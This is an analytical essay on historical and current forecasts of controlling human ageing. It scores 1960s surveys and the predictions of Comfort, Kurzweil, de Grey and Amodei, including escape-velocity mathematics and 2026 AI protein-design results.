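Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. At least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then changed the item to a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests and defined "comprehend" as the ability to answer printed questions in English. The median forecast fell first to 1995 and then to 1990. The new item was much easier to score, but it was no longer about superintelligence. A machine could pass the tests without being able to do research, so the 1990 median is weak evidence of when the panel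 expected machines to surpass people in general.

The science panel may also have known little about ageing. Gordon and Helmer listed all 82 participants by profession: engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians, economists, social scientists, writers, operations analysts and one military officer. They had no category for biologists or doctors, although a few may have been counted as physical scientists. But this can't fully explain the miss, since the forecast about hereditary defects was accurate. In 2000, French doctors reported restoring the immune systems of infants with a fatal inherited disorder by giving them a working gene.

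Helmer returned to these forecasts in *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967), a talk for a conference in Tokyo. He thought that highly intelligent machines would very probably be effective collaborators with scientists and engineers by 2000. He listed control of ageing among less probable developments that still had "a good chance". He also expected total scientific output to grow at least tenfold by 2000, with five times as many scientists, each at least twice as productive because of better instruments and computers.

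These ideas make up most of the joined claim, but Helmer didn't combine them. The 1964 survey covered each development in isolation. He recognised this as a limitation and wanted future surveys to include questions about how one development would change the chance of another. A panel that estimated the chance of controlling ageing if highly intelligent machines came first would have been forecasting the joined claim.

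### What specialists in ageing expected

Alex Comfort, later much more famous for writing *The Joy of Sex*, was among the world's best-known researchers on ageing. In February 1970 he spoke to a society of Scottish actuaries. Comfort (1970), in *Gerontology*, began with the point Stine had missed, that medicine had helped many more people reach 75 or 80 but hadn't changed the age at which people grow old. Curing heart disease, cancer and stroke completely would add only five to seven years to life expectancy at birth, and at most two years at age 65, because people would soon die of something else.

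Comfort therefore wanted to slow ageing itself. He cited evidence that several simple diets and chemicals could lengthen the lives of rats and mice by 20 to 40%. Testing them in people by waiting for deaths would take 20 or 30 years, so he proposed measuring many traits that change with age, such as skin elasticity, hearing and reaction to mental tests, in 100 to 500 people over three to five years. If treatment slowed all these changes, it would probably delay death too.

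He thought it "virtually certain" that somebody would be running experiments of this kind by 1975. If scientists did some decent experiments on people, he said, there was a "reasonable probability" of at least one proven way to extend vigorous life by up to 20% by 1990. He expected the method to be simple and cheap. He compared his forecast with two surveys. One, by the drug company Smith, Kline and French, had a median date of 1993 for a significant extension of life by controlling ageing. He gave the median in the other, by RAND, as 2023.

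No such treatment existed by 1990, and none exists now. A gain of one year would satisfy the wording "up to 20%", but nobody has proved that any drug or diet slows human ageing by even that much. The experiments also started later than forecast. The best-known trial of this kind, CALERIE, in which healthy adults ate less for two years, began enrolling participants in 2007.

Comfort based his dates on American spending on ageing research merely staying at about $40 million a year. By the early 2020s, the US National Institute on Aging had a budget of more than $4 billion. Much of that went to Alzheimer's disease, and prices had risen about eightfold, but funding for the basic biology of ageing didn't fall below what he assumed, so a lack of money doesn't explain why his dates were wrong. The weak point was the step from rodents to people. Comfort knew this, and in one version of his forecast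 he wrote that success would come "if by good luck" a rodent technique worked directly in humans.

In the journal Science in 1971, the American biologist and ethicist Leon Kass suggested that research on ageing might add 20 to 40 years to human life. American life expectancy was then about 71, so it would have risen to between 91 and 111 if everybody had gained those years. It has not reached that range, and the oldest people do not live to 133 or more, as they would if the gain had applied only to the maximum lifespan.

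Comfort and Kass expected human biologists to find the treatments, using methods that already existed or soon would. Neither gave any role to superhuman machines.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, contains the largest set of forecasts from the period. They listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. One was a substantial increase in life expectancy, with postponed ageing and "limited rejuvenation". A second list, of less likely possibilities, included "true" artificial intelligence, direct links between brains and computers, and life spans of 100 to 150 years. Life expectancies well beyond 150 appeared in a third list, of radical possibilities.

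In 1967, two professional forecasters thought modest progress against ageing was more likely by 2000 than a thinking machine. They were right that true AI wouldn't arrive by then. Their ageing forecast is harder to score because it had three parts: a substantial rise in life expectancy, the postponement of ageing, and rejuvenation. American life expectancy rose by about six years between 1967 and 2000, which some judges would call substantial. But most of the forecast failed, because doctors still couldn't postpone ageing or rejuvenate anyone.

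For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight reviewers judge all hundred forecasts. They rated fewer than half as good and timely, meaning that the innovation had occurred in the twentieth century. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field, including health.

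The difference is large in Brier scores. Suppose that "very likely" means 90%. A forecaster who says 90% and is right half the time scores 0.41 on average, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A forecaster who says 90% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.17. Kahn and Wiener were therefore somewhat overconfident about computers, and so overconfident about everything else that they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

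Their correct forecasts included home computers, pocket telephones and the use of computers throughout business, but they also predicted artificial moons to light large areas at night, undersea colonies and human hibernation. RAND's panels had a similar record outside computing. They expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. Forecasters of the 1960s were therefore too optimistic about other fields as well as biology.

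### How much longer people live

These are the changes since about 1968:

| Measure | About 1968 | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US life expectancy at birth | 70.2 | 79.0 (2024) |
| Years left to Americans aged 65 | About 15 | Nearly 20 |
| World life expectancy at birth | About 55 | About 73 |
| Greatest verified age | 113 | 122 |

World life expectancy rose most, mainly because far fewer children in poor countries now die. This greatly improved human life, but rich countries had already made the same kind of progress, and it needed no control over ageing. In the United States, life expectancy was the same in 1968 as in 1961, when Stine forecast that it would go to infinity. Since then it has risen by about nine years, or roughly two months per year.

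The gain at 65 shows that Comfort was too pessimistic about ordinary medicine. He thought that even complete cures for heart disease, cancer and stroke would add at most two years at that age. Americans have gained nearly five without a complete cure for any of the three. Falling smoking rates, drugs for high blood pressure and better treatment of heart attacks helped. His calculation assumed that people saved from one disease would soon die from another, but those who reach 65 today are healthier than their grandparents were. They may age a little more slowly, although most of the gain could come from less damage earlier in life.

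The record age rose by nine years, but Jeanne Calment had set the present record by 1997 and nobody has come close to it since. A record also depends on how well governments keep birth certificates and on how many people reach extreme old age, so it could rise without any change in how people age, because many more people now live to 100.

The forecasts of modest gains from ordinary medicine were roughly right or even too low, but every dated forecast here that depended on controlling ageing has missed its date. The RAND panel's range extends furthest into the future, since by its rule of thumb a quarter of the members would have expected an even chance only after 2057.

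### Why the computing forecasts did better

Forecasters of computing had measurements of the quantities their predictions depended on. Helmer reported that in twenty years the cost of electronic components had fallen by a factor of 100,000 and their speed had risen by the same factor. Engineers could test a new component within weeks, and each improvement made another class of product affordable. Kahn and Wiener could predict pocket telephones or home computers by assuming that a well-documented trend would continue for a few more decades, which it did.

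There was no comparable trend in ageing. Life expectancy was rising, but the better measure of ageing was how steeply the risk of death climbs with age, and that had hardly changed. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted no progress. Those who predicted control of ageing were relying on a future discovery, and they had little evidence for when it would happen.

This explanation also fits the mixed results within computing. The forecasts about faster machines, data banks and networks came true more or less on time. Forecasts that required machines to understand something were decades late, even though they relied on the same hardware. RAND expected automatic translation to improve world communication by 1984, but good machine translation for many languages came only in the 2010s. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century for a similar reason.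 Researchers could extrapolate a steady trend in computing power, but they didn't know how much power intelligence would require or how to produce intelligence from it.

They eventually learned how, in large part because hardware became cheap, as forecasters had predicted. Forecasts that set late dates for machine intelligence thus began to come true in the 2020s. The forecasts about ageing are about as old, and some set earlier dates, but no treatment has yet measurably slowed the rise in human mortality with age.

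## The argument that medicine will outpace ageing

Forecasters in the 1960s had a reliable trend for computing but not for ageing. Ray Kurzweil and the British researcher Aubrey de Grey each offered a way around this. Kurzweil argues that medicine is becoming a branch of computing and will start to improve as fast as computers do. De Grey argues that doctors can repair the damage ageing causes without fully understanding how it arises. Both conclude that medicine could eventually add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year, the idea Campbell had sketched in 1949.

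### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claims that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to make the next. For example, the first computer designers drew their circuits by hand, while later ones used software running on earlier computers. His model relates V, the computing power that a dollar buys, to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, both grow exponentially. Kurzweil also argues that people spend more on computers as computers become more useful, so the growth rate itself rises, which he calls double exponential growth. His algebra is faulty, because the solution he gives grows like e^(kt²), which is slower than a double exponential, but the curve he fitted to historical data is a true double exponential.

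Exponential trends usually end when something runs out. Kurzweil accepts this for any single method, but argues that a new method then continues the trend. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer hold a vacuum, and then transistors replaced them. He counts five such methods, from the 1890 US census machines to modern chips. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Stine had made a similar argument from vehicle speeds, but Kurzweil had better data, covering 49 machines over a century.

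His curve implied that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 20,000 trillion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. A leading graphics card that year cost about $1,600 and did about 80 trillion per second in standard arithmetic, or perhaps thirty times more in the least precise arithmetic that AI systems can use. So the curve was too high by a factor of at least ten. Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time lengthened to two years or more instead of continuing to shrink as his curve predicted.

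The law is much harder to test outside computing, because nobody has a unit for progress in general. Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. At that pace, a century would bring roughly 15,000 years of progress at the starting rate, though he puts the figure at about 20,000. The historian Michael Bess objects that such growth cannot last. In *Appendix L*, he considers a version in which one block of progress takes 14 years and the next takes seven. If each block kept taking half as long as the one before, progress would become infinite after 28 years, as in hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil replies that growth always stays finite and that the physical limits on computing are more than a century away.

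### Medicine as an information technology

In an interview with Brown (2006), in *Mavericks of Medicine*, Kurzweil says that for most of history, finding a drug was largely luck. Chemists might test 50,000 substances to find one that lowered blood pressure, without knowing why it worked. He thinks this is changing because biology "has become an information technology", and biologists can now read genes, trace the chemical steps that lead to a disease, and design a drug to block one of those steps.

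Kurzweil's favourite evidence is the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its fifteen years, it had sequenced only 1% of the genome, and critics called it a failure. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1% into more than 100%. The price of sequencing a genome then fell from about $50 million in 2003 to $399 in 2023, according to Kurzweil (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*. It therefore halved about every 14 months.

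Kurzweil and the doctor Terry Grossman describe the route to much longer life as a series of "bridges", each of which keeps people alive until the next is ready. The first is healthy living with today's knowledge. Kurzweil was taking 250 supplements a day when Hamilton interviewed him in *Chasing Immortality* (2005), though he expected them only to give him more time. The second bridge is biotechnology, which would turn off harmful genes, add useful ones, and replace worn-out cells with young ones made from the patient's own skin.

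The third bridge is robots the size of blood cells. Kurzweil once watched one of his white blood cells take an hour and a half to destroy a bacterium. He cites designs by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas for robots that would do it in seconds, and expects later versions to correct DNA errors and clear blocked arteries. The fourth bridge is backing up the mind on a computer.

Cheaper sequencing has not brought matching gains in lifespan. While the price of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of about 125,000, American life expectancy rose from about 77 to 78.4 years. After reading a gene, researchers still have to find out what it does, change it safely in living tissue, and show that patients benefit.

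Kurzweil replies that the large early gains came from defeating infections, which were easier targets than cancer or Alzheimer's disease. By his figures, American life expectancy rose by ten years between 1880 and 1900 but by only two between 1980 and 2000, though official figures put the later gain at about three. He thinks that AI is only now making biotechnology powerful enough to attack the harder diseases, and that an exponential process looks slow at first.

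This reply is reasonable, but it abandons an argument Kurzweil used to make. In a 2001 talk for the website Edge, he described life expectancy as an exponential trend that had added a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a few weeks a year in the nineteenth, and was now adding more than a hundred days a year. If the gains have been slowing since about 1950, as he now says, there was no accelerating trend to extend, and his forecast depends on what AI will do for medicine, which cannot be inferred from past life expectancy.

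Some of his early examples also turned out badly. In 2006 he praised torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug designed to raise "good" cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that destroys it. The drug did raise good cholesterol, but that December Pfizer stopped its trial of 15,000 people because 82 of those taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of the others.

In interviews from 2005 to 2016 he also described an experiment in which mice without a certain gene in their fat cells ate freely, stayed slim and lived about 20% longer. Doctors still have no treatment based on it. These cases show that most of the work can remain after researchers understand a mechanism, but not that biotechnology will fail.

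### De Grey's seven kinds of damage

De Grey trained as a computer scientist before he turned to ageing. He starts from the idea that the body's normal chemistry causes damage as a side effect, and that this damage makes people ill once enough of it has built up. To slow ageing, researchers would have to alter that chemistry, which is extremely complicated. To repair the damage, they could leave the chemistry alone. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argues that the damage falls into just seven categories and that researchers can already foresee a repair for each:

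| Damage | Proposed repair |
| --- | --- |
| Cells that die without replacement | Add new cells grown from stem cells |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Remove the gene that lets cells divide without limit, and restock tissues with stem cells |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Put spare copies of the mitochondrial genes in the cell nucleus |
| Harmful cells that refuse to die | Kill them selectively |
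| Links between proteins that stiffen tissue | Break the links with drugs |
| Waste outside cells | Train the immune system to clear it |
| Waste inside cells | Add enzymes from bacteria that can digest it |

Repair has a large advantage for people who are already old, because it removes existing damage. De Grey expects much less from drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet. Many of his colleagues hoped these drugs would lengthen human life by 20%, as such diets do in rodents. He argues that the diets add about the same number of months to the lives of long-lived species as short-lived ones, not the same percentage. A diet that gives a mouse an extra year might give a person little more than that.

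De Grey (2007), in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, says that it will almost certainly take centuries to maintain people as thoroughly as enthusiasts maintain vintage cars, but he thinks partial repair would be enough. If the first therapies gave a woman of 60 another 30 years of youthful life, she would be in the same state at 90 as she was at 60, because the damage they left behind would have kept building up. But researchers would have had those 30 years to learn how to remove some of that damage. If they succeeded, she might not be in the same state again until 120.

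The argument's weakness is that each round of therapy is harder than the last, since it must deal with the damage that earlier therapies couldn't remove. People would also reach ages at which nobody knows what goes wrong. De Grey replies that once the first therapies work, societies will spend so much on the problem that researchers will find new kinds of damage well before that damage kills anyone.

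### The dispute over the repair programme

Most specialists were unconvinced. In November 2005 the journal EMBO Reports published a statement by 28 of them, including Thomas Kirkwood. They objected that nobody had shown that any of de Grey's proposed repairs lengthened the life of any animal, and that his plan combined many steps, each very optimistic on its own. Several of them were looking for drugs to slow ageing, and they did not claim that it was untreatable.

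De Grey replied in the same journal that repairing damage is an engineering problem, and that much of the relevant evidence came from outside his critics' fields. He also complained that they had dismissed the plan as a whole without explaining why particular repairs would fail.

The surgeon Sherwin Nuland had already profiled de Grey for MIT's magazine Technology Review. According to the magazine's *Rewriting Life*, Nuland found him a brilliant visionary but concluded that his strategies wouldn't work. The magazine and de Grey's own foundation then offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that the programme was too wrong to deserve serious debate.

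In 2006 a panel of judges that included the genome scientist Craig Venter decided that no entry had shown de Grey's programme to be unworthy of debate. They gave half the prize money to a group led by the geneticist Preston Estep for the most eloquent attempt, and described the programme as a collection of mostly untested hypotheses. De Grey could call this a victory, but it was an easy one, since an idea can deserve debate and still be unlikely to work.

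Later experiments are better evidence than the prize. In 2016, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that removing some senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but do not die, lengthened the median lifespan of mice by about a quarter. That result counts against part of the 2005 statement.

Results in people are weaker. Two recent antibody drugs clear much of the waste protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. They slow decline by roughly a quarter to a third over 18 months, but patients don't recover. De Grey could reply that clearing one kind of damage leaves the other six. That may be true, but then no trial of a single repair can refute him. A fair test would combine most of the repairs in each old animal.

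### How fast death rates would have to fall

Suppose that death rates fall steadily at every age. The Gompertz law becomes

h(x, t) = a·e^(bx − rt)

where t is the number of years from now and r is how fast death rates fall. Now follow one person who is aged x₀ today. After t years their age is x₀ + t, so their own hazard is

a·e^(b(x₀ + t) − rt) = a·e^(bx₀) · e^((b − r)t)

The first part is their hazard today. The second part rises with time if r is less than b, stays constant if r equals b, and falls if r is greater than b. So medicine reaches escape velocity when r is at least b. If hazard doubles every eight years, b is ln 2 / 8, or about 0.087, and death rates at every age must fall by about 8% a year. De Grey's figure is about 10% because he assumes hazard rises slightly faster with age.

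In these terms medicine offsets r/b years of ageing each year. The table applies this to a 60-year-old man, using the values for US men given earlier and assuming that the fall continues for the rest of his life:

| Yearly fall in death rates | Months of ageing offset each year | His hazard doubles every | Average years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 8.2 years | 23 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 9.2 years | 24 |
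| 3% | 4.3 | 12.7 years | 29 |
| 5% | 7.2 | 20.6 years | 37 |
| 8.1% | 12 | Never | 105 |

Most of the benefit comes near the threshold. Going from 1% to 3% gives him about five more years, and going from 5% to 8.1% gives him nearly seventy.

Few populations have sustained even a 3% annual fall in death rates at the ages when most people die. One of the fastest falls was among Japanese women in their early eighties, whose death rate fell by about 3% a year between 1970 and 2000. Death rates have fallen faster among children. Infant mortality in Japan fell by more than 6% a year from 1947 to 1990, which is still short of 8%. Rates have occasionally fallen faster for a few years when doctors found a treatment for a major cause of death, such as tuberculosis, but such falls slow once that cause is rare.

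Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, notes that the highest national life expectancy had risen by a steady three months a year for 150 years. Kurzweil gives higher figures. In a 2024 talk quoted by Jefferson Public Radio, he said that people get back four months for each year they live, and by June 2026 his figure was five. Yet life expectancy for Americans aged 65 has risen by only a little over one month a year since 1968. Kurzweil sometimes limits the claim to people who are diligent about their health. Such people do live longer, but this is mostly a one-time gain and doesn't show that medicine adds more to their lives each year.

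Reaching escape velocity would not make anyone immortal. People whose death rate stayed at 1% a year would live another 100 years on average. Half would die within 69 years, and only about one in 22,000 would live another thousand. Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* (2004) compares such people to radioactive atoms, which have the same half-life however old they are.

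To do better, medicine has to exceed escape velocity. De Grey claims that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Under a permanent 10% fall, the formula gives a finite total risk over all future time, so some people would never die. The chance of never dying is 63% for a man who is 60 when the fall begins, 8% at 80, and about 0.25% at 90, which is why a small difference in age matters so much. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because they require deaths from accidents and murder to keep falling by 10% a year forever.

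### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil has been predicting when we will reach escape velocity for 25 years. In his 2001 talk, he expected it within ten years. In 2013, he told the Wall Street Journal that baby boomers needed to hang on for another 15 years, in an interview quoted by Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity*. He told Hochman (2016) in *The Playboy Interview* that it would come around 2029. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan*, Kurzweil (2024) predicted that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach it around 2030. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that he said roughly 2032 in an October 2025 lecture, and Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026) gives the same date.

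| Year of forecast | Escape velocity expected | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | By 2011 | 10 |
| 2013 | About 2028 | 15 |
| 2016 | About 2029 | 13 |
| 2024 | About 2030 | 6 |
| 2025 | About 2032 | 7 |
| 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

A reader of Fight Aging! complained in 2013 that the predicted date for medicine to outpace ageing was always 15 years away. The complaint was fair then but is less so now, because the date moved by 17 years between 2001 and 2013 and by only four in the 13 years since. The forecast for 2011 was wrong, and it is too early to judge the current one.

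Some of his other forecast dates have passed. Coast to Coast AM's *Life Extension* (2005) lists his forecasts of a life span above 100 by 2019 and about 120 by 2029. American life expectancy in 2019 was just under 79. In 2005 he told Hamilton that people would have mastered their biology "to a large extent" within 15 years, and would be able to maintain their bodies indefinitely within 20 to 25. The first forecast was wrong, and the period for the second ends in 2030. In 2016 he expected doctors to start using tiny robots in the 2020s to assist the immune system, which they have not yet done.

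His date for the singularity has been steadier. In 2001 he put it shortly before the middle of the century, and he has since usually said 2045. An interview with Levine (2006) in *The New Human* gives "about 49 years", which would mean 2055, but this may be a misprint for 39. His forecast of what will happen in 2045 has changed more than the date. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by then, but in the 2025 lecture he said a millionfold.

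### De Grey's dates and odds

In 2004 de Grey wrote that effective rejuvenation for humans was probably at least 25 years away and could take 100. In 2011 he told Reuters there was a 50% chance of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within about 25 years, or by about 2036. In 2021 he gave the same odds of reaching escape velocity by 2036. He has also allowed at least a 10% chance that it will take a century.

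He expected success in mice to come first. His target was to treble the remaining life of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal span. Mice that would normally die at three would get treatment at two and live to five, a 200% increase in their remaining life. In 2004 he saw a high probability of reaching this within ten years if researchers received about $100 million a year. The best-known result by 2014 came from the drug rapamycin, which lengthened the remaining life of middle-aged mice by about 28% in males and 38% in females.

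De Grey never got the money. His foundation typically spent a few million dollars a year, so it would be unfair to score the mouse forecast as a simple miss. But the delay affects his human forecast. De Grey (2006), in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, guessed that moving from mice to humans might take "only a couple of decades". The mouse target is still unmet, so on that schedule, even if researchers met it tomorrow, human treatments would arrive in the mid-2040s. To reach escape velocity by 2036, researchers would have to move from mice to humans in less than half the time he allowed.

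## The argument that superhuman science will end ageing

Kurzweil extrapolates from computing, and de Grey relies on human researchers to repair the damage of ageing faster than it builds up. Supporters of a third argument hold that stopping ageing is physically possible, that research is slow mainly because expert thought is scarce, and that superintelligence would make such thought abundant. Their argument doesn't depend on a trend in medicine or a list of repairs. If they are right, the missed forecasts since the 1960s are weak evidence about the future, because only humans were doing the research.

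Bostrom takes the conclusion as a starting assumption in his 2026 paper, and supports it with a footnote to Robert Freitas, Dario Amodei and one of his own books. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

| Premise | Kind | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics allows people to stop or reverse ageing | Mostly theoretical | Strong |
| The treatments are simple enough to find and deliver | Empirical | Partial success in animals |
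| Scarce expert thought is the main thing slowing research | Empirical | Disputed |
| Superintelligence will arrive and make such thought abundant | Empirical | Open, though AI is improving quickly |
| The superintelligence will work on ageing in the way people want | Empirical | Open |

The safest part of the argument is that physics allows ageing to be reversed. The second law of thermodynamics implies that disorder grows in an isolated system, but a body takes in food and gives off heat, so it can use energy to repair itself. Cells can also start afresh. A baby is young even though it grows from the cells of parents who may be forty, and that line of cells goes back billions of years. But none of this shows that anybody could make an 80-year-old brain young again without losing the memories in it. And as with travel to other stars, knowing that physics allows something tells us very little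 about when it will happen.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a shortage of thought is what limits research. If biologists spend most of their time waiting for cells to grow or mice to age, a million extra geniuses would not speed up the work much.

### Amodei's compressed century

The fullest defence of that claim is Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and he worked in biology and neuroscience before he turned to AI. The essay takes its title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan and is unrelated to the book chapter of the same name that criticises Kurzweil.

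Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for weeks, and directs laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and he asks what it would achieve in the five to ten years after it arrives.

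He borrows his method from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and similarly, research that lacks something else gains little from more intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that could limit progress. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose among their many ideas. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Human laws, habits and the duty not to hurt anybody rule out some shortcuts, and the laws of physics rule out others.

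Amodei expects these limits to constrain progress tightly at first and less over time, because an AI could look for ways around them. For example, it might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

He thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Many also came from small, poorly funded projects. Since most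 don't depend on one another, large numbers of AI researchers could pursue them all at once.

This is decent evidence, though some of it has other explanations. Famous scientists may make repeated discoveries partly because they attract the most money and the best students. Some of the CRISPR delay was also due to a lack of data. Biologists worked out what the system was for only around 2005, by matching pieces of bacterial DNA to viral DNA, which required databases of viral DNA. More intelligence in 1990 would still have been limited by the shortage of data, which is one of the limits Amodei himself describes.

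He derives the "compressed 21st century", in which biologists and AI make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, from the tenfold figure. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. His reason is that more AI researchers can run more experiments in parallel, but a chain of experiments that each need the previous result takes years however many researchers there are. He expects clinical trials to delay good drugs by only about a year, which many critics dispute.

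Some LessWrong commenters found the forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* too timid. They argued that AI was unlikely to stop improving once it matched the best humans, and that far more capable systems could build tools to speed up experiments. Amodei had anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he expects AI to build smarter AI but thinks the extra intelligence will matter less than people imagine because other things will be in short supply. One commenter replied that nobody can be confident that every one of these bottlenecks is unavoidable, which is fair, though it is also uncertain whether all of them can be avoided.

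### From a compressed century to a lifespan of 150

Amodei says the compressed century might bring prevention or treatment for nearly all infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of 150. The cancer forecast is fairly close to the existing trend. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and a century at that pace would cut them by 87%.

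Amodei calls the lifespan forecast "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and another doubling would give 150. This reasoning has the same fault as Stine's curve, because the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths. A hundred more years of progress at the pace since 1968, even if compressed into fewer, would raise American life expectancy from 79 to about 96. At three months a year, the historical pace in the longest-lived countries, it would reach 104.

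Under the Gompertz law, with the values for US men, life expectancy is about 79. Raising it to 150 by preventing deaths equally at every age would require cutting death rates about 400-fold. Slowing ageing from birth would have the same effect if the risk of death doubled about every 17 years instead of every eight. Amodei accepts that the second doubling of life expectancy needs different treatments from the first, and says only that the size of the change has a precedent. His figure of 150 therefore depends on a guess that human biologists, on their own, would learn to slow ageing by more than half before 2100.

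He supports that guess with some biological evidence, writing that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% with few ill effects. But in the study he links to, an antibody that blocked IL-11, a protein involved in inflammation, raised the median lifespan of mice by about 25%. He also points out that some turtles live for 200 years, which shows that animals can live much longer than people do, though not that a human body can.

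He suggests that researchers most need a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing, one that a drug can't improve without slowing ageing itself. They could then test treatments in years rather than decades, as Comfort had hoped. Once people live to 150, they might have time to reach escape velocity, so that most people alive today could live as long as they want. He adds that there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

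### Curing disease and ending ageing

Amodei repeated the forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said that lifespans could double in as little as five to ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right". He reasoned that if biologists would need a century to double human lifespan, and AI can compress that century into a decade, then we should expect the doubling within that decade. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still warns that the response time of the physical world may hold back powerful AI.

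The heads of the other leading laboratories have mostly promised less. Two of them made statements in 2025 about ending disease that did not mention ageing. In February, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in an essay called *Three Observations* that people could now imagine a world in which "we cure all diseases". In April, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the American television programme 60 Minutes that AI might help to end disease within about a decade.

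The difference matters for lifespan because people cured of their diseases could still age at the same pace. But a cure for "all diseases" arguably has to include frailty and the slow failure of organs, which would make it close to a cure for ageing. Hassabis and Altman didn't say which they meant, so nobody could score either statement without first deciding what counts as a disease.

Altman's investments are more specific than his essay. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* reports that he put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. Ten years would be a major success by the standards of the past half-century, but it is about a seventh of the gain Amodei forecasts.

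### What AI did in biology in 2026

The most conventional route to ending ageing is for AI to do what biologists do now, faster and better. Amodei describes "a virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. An early success was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system built for the narrow task of predicting the shapes of proteins, which won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By late 2026 general-purpose models were also producing original results, and two of these show how close AI has come to being a virtual biologist.

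In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins. A protein that sticks to the right target can block a disease process, as the IL-11 antibody did in mice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* says the models worked from reasoning and general-purpose code, although older systems built for biology helped in the laboratory tests. In the main experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach. The model wrote code to generate suitable shapes, a specialised program proposed the chemical sequence for each shape, and others helped choose which candidates to make.

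Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the results:

| Test | Designs made | Designs that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New sequences for three entirely new shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| Redesigned loops on small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

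The success rate averaged 11% but varied widely between targets. Eighteen of the 35 successes were for the inflammatory protein IL-17A, and only one was for the hardest target, TrkA. The antibody figures are higher because the model started from molecules that already worked.

Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI's best reply is that the model proposed two sequences for one new shape that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, called the work a proof of feasibility and said key stages still need specialised systems. The original study of one such system, RFdiffusion, reported higher success rates, though laboratories define binding differently and vary in how strictly they filter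 candidates before testing.

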